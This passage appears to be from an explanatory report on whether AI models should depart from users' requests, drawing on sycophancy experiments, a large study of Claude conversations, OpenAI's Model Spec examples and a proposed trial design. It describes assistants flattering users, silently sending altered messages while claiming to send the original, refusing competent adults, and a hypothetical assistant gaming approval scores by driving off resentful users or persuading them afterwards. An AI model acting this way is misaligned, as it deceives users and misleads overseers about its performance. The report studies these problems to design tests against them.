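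The caps would prevent large conversions like Bob's, but a small push may still be enough to turn mild regret into approval. The formula also compares average preferences, so if the assistant is equally likely to make the man more hostile to his brother or more dependent on him, the two changes could cancel out, leaving a measured influence of zero. A further condition forbids making the user's beliefs less accurate, but it covers only matters of fact. Calling the brother "toxic" is partly a moral judgement, so the condition might not rule it out.

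Choosing the baseline also requires a judgement about what normal development looks like. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system, the right comparison might be a human tutor. They accept that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when somebody is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. They deliberately leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, so developers would have to settle both before applying the scheme to a real assistant.

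In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences are the right target. They propose that assistants follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have agreed on. An AI would then handle the man's midnight message as a good assistant would, and would not be rewarded for changing him until he approves. It may still need to predict what he will want in the morning, because a good human assistant would consider that too.

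### Assistants that take the user's side

Experiments on flattery show that people can prefer advice that makes them behave worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were to blame in a dispute. Forum members had judged all of these writers in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

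Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant set up either to take their side or not to. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering assistant were about one point more convinced afterwards that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the assistant more and were keener to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality.

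Nobody knew who had been at fault in these 800 conflicts, so some of the people who became more confident may have been right. But flattery had even larger effects on confidence in two other experiments, in which participants imagined being one of the forum writers whom others had judged to be at fault. Whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI system made no significant difference.

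People gave all these ratings straight after the advice, so the ratings don't show how many later wished the assistant had challenged them. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, are also no longer current. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared.

### Thumbs up, then regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, includes some evidence of what users said afterwards. The researchers used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to believe something false, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe cases were rare, ranging from about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false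 beliefs to 1 in 6,000 for actions. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of these risks.

Sharma and colleagues gauged users' opinions from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
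| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements that were not their own | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

Many of the regretted actions resembled the midnight message. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

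The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear to be that people like such help until they act on it and then regret it. Expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify conversations in which a user had acted against their values, so those conversations were bound to include many unhappy users. Someone who sent a message and was pleased with the result would not have been counted, nor would someone who regretted it but never returned to say so. Anthropic also points out that people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and that they are more likely to rate conversations that went unusually well or badly.

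The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs are more troubling. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs, and most showed no regret. As with Bob in the mathematical model, the conversation had changed the beliefs that users relied on to judge it. Asking for ratings later would not necessarily help, because false beliefs can last.

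Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and picked the answer scored highest by a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. This selection did not much change how likely the assistant was to take over. The scoring model was less biased than the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage the behaviour.

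### Users whom an assistant refused

Very little evidence exists on whether people later agree with an AI system's decision to decline or alter their requests, and none of the studies above followed such people to find out. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants heard unwelcome things about themselves, but the assistant did not refuse any of their requests. Liang and colleagues' better chatbot corrected customers' beliefs but left the purchase decision to them.

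Regret after getting help doesn't show that a user would have endorsed a refusal, because some of the people who regretted sending Claude's messages might also have resented being refused. As with hospital admissions, a developer would have to ask both the users it had refused and similar users it had helped.

Users whose requests were refused are also hard to follow up with. A hospital knows who its patients are and can call them a month after discharge, but a user can close the window and ask another assistant. If the user gives a thumbs down before leaving, the developer learns only that the refusal was annoying at the time.

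Developers also cannot rely on the 40% estimate for patients detained over their objections, because doctors had examined those patients and judged them ill enough to need hospital care. Most people who ask an assistant for something unwise are presumably able to make the decision themselves, and they may be less grateful for being stopped.

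## Designing and testing AI that may depart from a request

Developers must decide now, without better evidence, what an assistant should do with the midnight message to the brother. They have more choices than sending it or refusing. The table lists seven, starting with the one that leaves the man most in control.

| Response | What the assistant does | If it has misjudged him |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Sends the message | He can apologise but can't unsend it |
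| Comply with a warning | Warns him, then sends it unless he objects | He ignores the warning |
| Ask | Asks what he hopes the message will achieve | He answers, and the message goes |
| Propose a delay | Suggests waiting until morning | He tells it to send the message now |
| Offer an alternative | Shows him a milder message beside his own | He picks his own |
| Decline openly | Tells him it won't send the message | He sends it himself |
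| Act differently without saying so | Sends a milder message and lets him think it sent his | He can't correct it until he finds out |

An AI that complies with a request doesn't override the user's choice, but the result may be permanent. Drafting a message for the user is safer than sending it, because the user then has to send it themselves. This isn't always enough, since some Claude users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

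Warnings have the most public support. In the American experiments with gambles, far more people would correct somebody's mistake than would remove the option. But warnings can still affect the wrong people, as the health labels on drinks did. For example, a warning might make a cautious man hesitate to write to his brother even when he has good reason to, while a furious man ignores it.

Asking helps the assistant learn what the man wants, but it can also change what he wants. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate. "What do you hope he'll do?" and "Are you sure you want to hurt him?" could likewise get different answers at midnight. Constant requests for confirmation can also lead users to approve everything automatically, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for the models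 behind ChatGPT.

A delay makes sense if the man's anger will pass sooner than his reason for writing. Victoria's gambling scheme relies on the same idea when it makes people wait months before ending a ban, but there is little direct evidence on whether people are later glad of a one-night delay. The delay is only a suggestion if the man can override it by saying "send it now"; otherwise, holding the message until eight o'clock means refusing his request for eight hours.

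Much depends on how the assistant presents an alternative. If it shows only the milder draft, the man may send that draft because it is there, much as people kept the answers already ticked on their advance directives. Showing both drafts makes this less likely.

An open refusal overrides him more, though less than a locked ward does, because he can still write to his brother without help. A refusal would be harder to bypass if the assistant controlled somebody's bank account. In the hospital studies, patients who felt heard and fairly treated were more satisfied, which suggests that the assistant should give its reason for refusing and respond to his answer.

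### Changing the message without telling him

Suppose the assistant sends "I need some space for a while" but tells the man it sent his original message. This may prevent more harm than an open refusal, because he won't send the original himself. But if he was cutting off a brother who had threatened him, the brother now thinks they are still on speaking terms, and the man doesn't know it. Every other response in the table gives him a chance to correct the assistant, so this one needs a far more reliable prediction. The substitution also deceives the brother, who never consented to it.

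In a minor example of the same thing from OpenAI's rules, a developer has told an assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. If the assistant gives the distance in kilometres without mentioning the conflict, OpenAI counts that as misleading the user. However, companies that build products on OpenAI's models can explicitly tell the models to conceal some things. In another example, an assistant named Fred is allowed to hide which model it runs on, although OpenAI warns that misleading people this way may break its usage policies.

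It is also nearly impossible to test a silent change by asking people about it. If researchers ask the man a month later without telling him about the change, he will judge his original message, which was never sent. He may even defend the altered version if he sees it, as people in the choice blindness experiments defended faces they had rejected. If the researchers tell him about the change first, it is no longer silent.

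Comparing people whose messages the assistant changed with people whose messages it left alone would miss another harm, the loss of trust, because it would affect both groups. Once users know that the assistant sometimes changes messages, all of them have a reason to check everything it sends.

A silent change is easiest to justify when the user arranged it in advance. For example, a man might ask the assistant to soften anything he writes to his brother after midnight and to tell him about the changes at breakfast. He would then have agreed to the concealment, and researchers could ask him about it the same morning.

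### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI generally lets the user decide. It wants a model to behave like a conscientious employee, who may politely push back on a request that seems to be against the user's interests "while remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". This resembles the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that assistants should follow the standards of their role. The model should raise a concern briefly, to clear up a misunderstanding rather than to persuade. It must not go beyond what it and the user have agreed the task covers, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. For example, it may advise someone on a quarrel with a colleague, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

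OpenAI has a fairly small set of rules that users can't override and a larger set of defaults that they can, partly because of concerns about its own power. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Some of OpenAI's examples are more protective than this suggests. In one, a user who is tired of missing promotions plans to quit tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter. In the approved answer, the assistant recalls that the user is saving for a home, holds off on the letter and suggests other steps. OpenAI counts simply writing the letter as a violation. But a letter is only a draft, so the assistant could have written it and raised the concern in the same reply. The user's savings goal is also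 weaker evidence than a self-binding plan, in which the user would have asked to be stopped from quitting.

In another example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply encourages rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one, and lists no flights. The case for departing from the request is much stronger here because the user may be manic and may lack decision-making capacity, so OpenAI treats this as a rule that users can't override. But the assistant never tells the user that it won't search, so its refusal is not fully open. It could also have listed fares and refused only to book, since looking at fares doesn't commit the user to anything, though a list might add to the user's excitement.

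OpenAI's rules also make self-binding difficult. If two instructions from a user conflict, the later one normally takes precedence. Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, would probably get her burger by asking for it. A developer could build a product that held her to the plan, because developers' instructions outrank users'.

OpenAI publishes tests of how well its models comply with these rules, and reports broad improvement over time. The tests measure whether a model does what OpenAI intends, not whether users later approve. OpenAI also changes the rules, and writes them to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of what its models do. Anthropic trains Claude on a published constitution and warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to it.

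### Breaks, age limits and crisis alerts

Developers also build protections into the product around the model. In August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders during long ChatGPT sessions. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*, one reads, "is this a good time for a break?" OpenAI also announced at the time that ChatGPT should help users think through questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer them. Someone who wanted a straight opinion would find this approach mildly paternalistic, but she can still make her own decision.

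The reminders could have come sooner. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that safety researchers had the idea for them after a study of heavy users, but some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. Even if the critics were right about the study, a reminder that users can dismiss in a second needs much less evidence than a forced break would.

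Age limits are harder for users to dismiss. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Teenagers get extra safeguards on subjects such as self-harm, romantic role play, dangerous activities and body image. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies these safeguards by default, and adults have to verify their age to remove them. A misclassified adult therefore stays in the restricted version unless they act, as with a default pension plan, so OpenAI can't treat staying as approval.

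For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. This is close to the wager Dworkin said parents make, that their children will later see the restrictions as wise. OpenAI could test this by asking users what they think of the restrictions once they turn 18.

The strongest of these measures is to alert someone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert in a crisis. The contact has a week to accept the role. If automated systems later detect a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them first. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they are concerned, the contact receives a short message that says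 self-harm has come up but includes none of the chat.

This resembles a self-binding directive, except that the user can remove the contact at any time. That protects someone who named a relative they no longer trust, but it also lets a person in crisis cancel the plan when they need it. An alert can't be taken back once sent, and OpenAI acknowledges that one "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". It would therefore be useful to know how many alerts users considered mistaken, and how many of those users were glad of the alert anyway.

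Most published tests don't measure whether users later endorse an AI's departure from their request. The M.I.T. laboratory that worked on the study of heavy users later found that a newer model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. OpenAI tests its models on deliberately difficult cases and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Such tests can show whether a reply is safe, but a simulated crisis involves no real user who could be asked about the reply a month later.

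### The risks of deferring and of second-guessing

One reason not to always defer to users is that some have come to harm. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The company had also admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. An assistant that writes a cruel message in two seconds makes it easier to send one, so it plays a part in the decision. Rare failures also add up over many conversations. The rarest severe risk that Sharma and colleagues found, of users acting against their own values, would still arise in roughly 170 of every million conversations.

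Another argument against second-guessing is that even a low error rate produces many mistakes across a large number of requests. Suppose that 10,000 of a million requests come from people who would later endorse being stopped. A system that flags 80% of those requests and 5% of the rest would flag 8,000 correctly and 49,500 wrongly.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Would endorse being stopped | 10,000 | 8,000 |
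| Would not | 990,000 | 49,500 |

Although this system is fairly accurate, 86% of the people it flags (49,500 of 57,500) would not endorse being stopped. Psychiatrists have an easier task in this respect, because most of the people they evaluate have already worried somebody. A single model can also repeat the same misjudgement with millions of users, while doctors' judgements vary. If its developers have the bias that Ambuehl and colleagues found, in which patient people impose patience on others, users could find it very hard to avoid one company's idea of a sensible life.

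These arguments conflict less than they seem to because they concern different responses. Asking each flagged person one question would take a few seconds from the 49,500 who knew what they wanted, and might help 8,000 avoid something they would regret. Refusing everyone would insult those 49,500. A mild response does little harm when it is unwelcome, so to be worthwhile it needs a much lower chance of later approval than a refusal does. This supports giving competent adults warnings, questions and delays that they can reject. Refusing for the person's own good should require much stronger evidence, such as signs of a crisis or a plan the person made earlier.

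### Testing a suggestion to wait

A developer could test whether users endorse even a mild departure from a request, such as an assistant suggesting that they wait until morning before it sends an angry message. The developer would first recruit users who agree to join a study in which the assistant may sometimes suggest a delay. These users may be more open to advice than others, so the result might not apply to everyone.

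When a suitable request arrives, the system records its exact wording and two predictions: how likely the user is to approve later if the system suggests waiting, and how likely they are to approve if it just sends the message. Recording the predictions in advance prevents anyone from changing them after users answer. It also lets researchers check their accuracy, because about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of approving should approve.

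The system then decides at random whether to comply or to suggest waiting. It should not randomize where either choice could be dangerous. Somebody in a suicidal crisis needs help whichever group they would be assigned to, and somebody telling a violent partner to stay away may need the message sent at once. If the system normally departs from requests above some risk score, researchers could learn a little about riskier cases by comparing people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should be very similar.

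Some users will reject the suggestion and send the message straight away. Researchers should still count them in the group that got the suggestion. Moving them to the other group would leave the suggestion group with the people who were already inclined to wait.

Interviewers then put four separate questions to both groups, matching the wording as closely as possible.

| Subject | Assistant suggested waiting | Assistant sent the message |
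|---|---|---|
| Need | Did you need someone to slow you down? | Did you need someone to slow you down? |
| Rightness | Was it right or wrong to suggest waiting? | Was it right or wrong to send it without suggesting a wait? |
| Fair treatment | Did it take what you said seriously? | Did it take what you said seriously? |
| The same again | Would you want it to suggest waiting next time? | Would you want it to send the message at once next time? |

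They could ask after a day, a month and six months. Annoyance should be greatest after a day, the brother will probably have replied within a month, and by six months people may have got used to whatever happened. Being asked can itself change people's views, as Kanwal and Tran point out, so they should question a random part of each group only at six months. If those answers match everyone else's at six months, the earlier interviews probably had little effect.

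Someone other than the assistant, ideally an outside research organisation, should interview the users. Users may be polite to an assistant they will need again, and the assistant could argue its own case. The choice of interviewer may also affect who agrees to take part, as in the Irish hospital study, so the researchers should report how many people in each group are missing and how many stopped using the product.

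Developers should also count how many people are angry. If 90 people rate the assistant's decision 7 out of 10 and 10 people rate it 0, the average is 6.3, about the same as if all 100 mildly approved. Those 10 may include someone whose urgent message arrived too late.

### 590 people in each group

Suppose 55% of people approve when the assistant simply sends the message, and 63% approve when it suggests waiting. This eight-point gap is the same size as the rise in approval between the two European hospital interviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is really no difference, the trial needs

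(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.63 × 0.37) / (0.63 − 0.55)² ≈ 590

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary.

All 590 people in each group have to answer the question. If half the participants drop out, as in the English hospital study, the developer has to recruit 1,180 per group. Recruiting more people restores the precision but doesn't remove any bias caused by dropout.

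Detecting a smaller difference takes a far larger trial. If half the users reject the suggestion at once and hearing it doesn't change how they feel, the difference between groups shrinks from eight points to four, and each group needs about 2,400 people. A developer that wants separate results for marginal cases needs that many of them in each group. Large AI companies, unlike most hospitals, serve enough people to run trials this large.

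### Raising the score without helping anyone

Once a developer trains a system to increase approval, the approval score may stop measuring what it did before. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. For example, a hypothetical assistant could push users to wait so insistently that those who resent it leave, and the score would rise because they no longer give ratings.

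| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Users told to wait | 200 | 200 |
| Answered a month later | 160 | 100 |
| Approved | 88 | 70 |
| Approval among those who answered | 55% | 70% |
| Known approvals among all 200 | 44% | 35% |

A company that looked only at people who answered would report a 15-point improvement. Some of those who left may have approved too, so the true approval rate after training could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. But the rise in missing users from 40 to 100 should make the company suspicious.

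The system could also choose easier cases by suggesting a wait mainly to people who already had doubts. Most of them would approve, though many would have waited anyway. A randomised comparison group would show this, because about as many people in that group would change their minds before the message was sent.

Persuasion afterwards is harder to detect. The assistant might keep telling the man that his message would have been a disaster, which he can't check because he never sent it. To test for this, researchers could stop the assistant from raising the subject again with a random half of the users who waited. If approval is much higher in the other half, the later conversations are probably producing some of it. That influence could be legitimate if the assistant is helping people think, so researchers would need to read the conversations and compare its claims with what happened when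 similar users did send their messages. They should also compare people's later answers with the goals they stated before the quarrel.

The assistant could raise its score most easily by making changes silently, since users don't complain about overrides they never notice. Interviews can't uncover these changes, but the developer can find them by routinely comparing what users asked for with what the assistant did. The developer should also keep the outside interviews out of training. If the training score rises while approval in those interviews stays flat, the assistant has probably learned to raise its score without serving users better.
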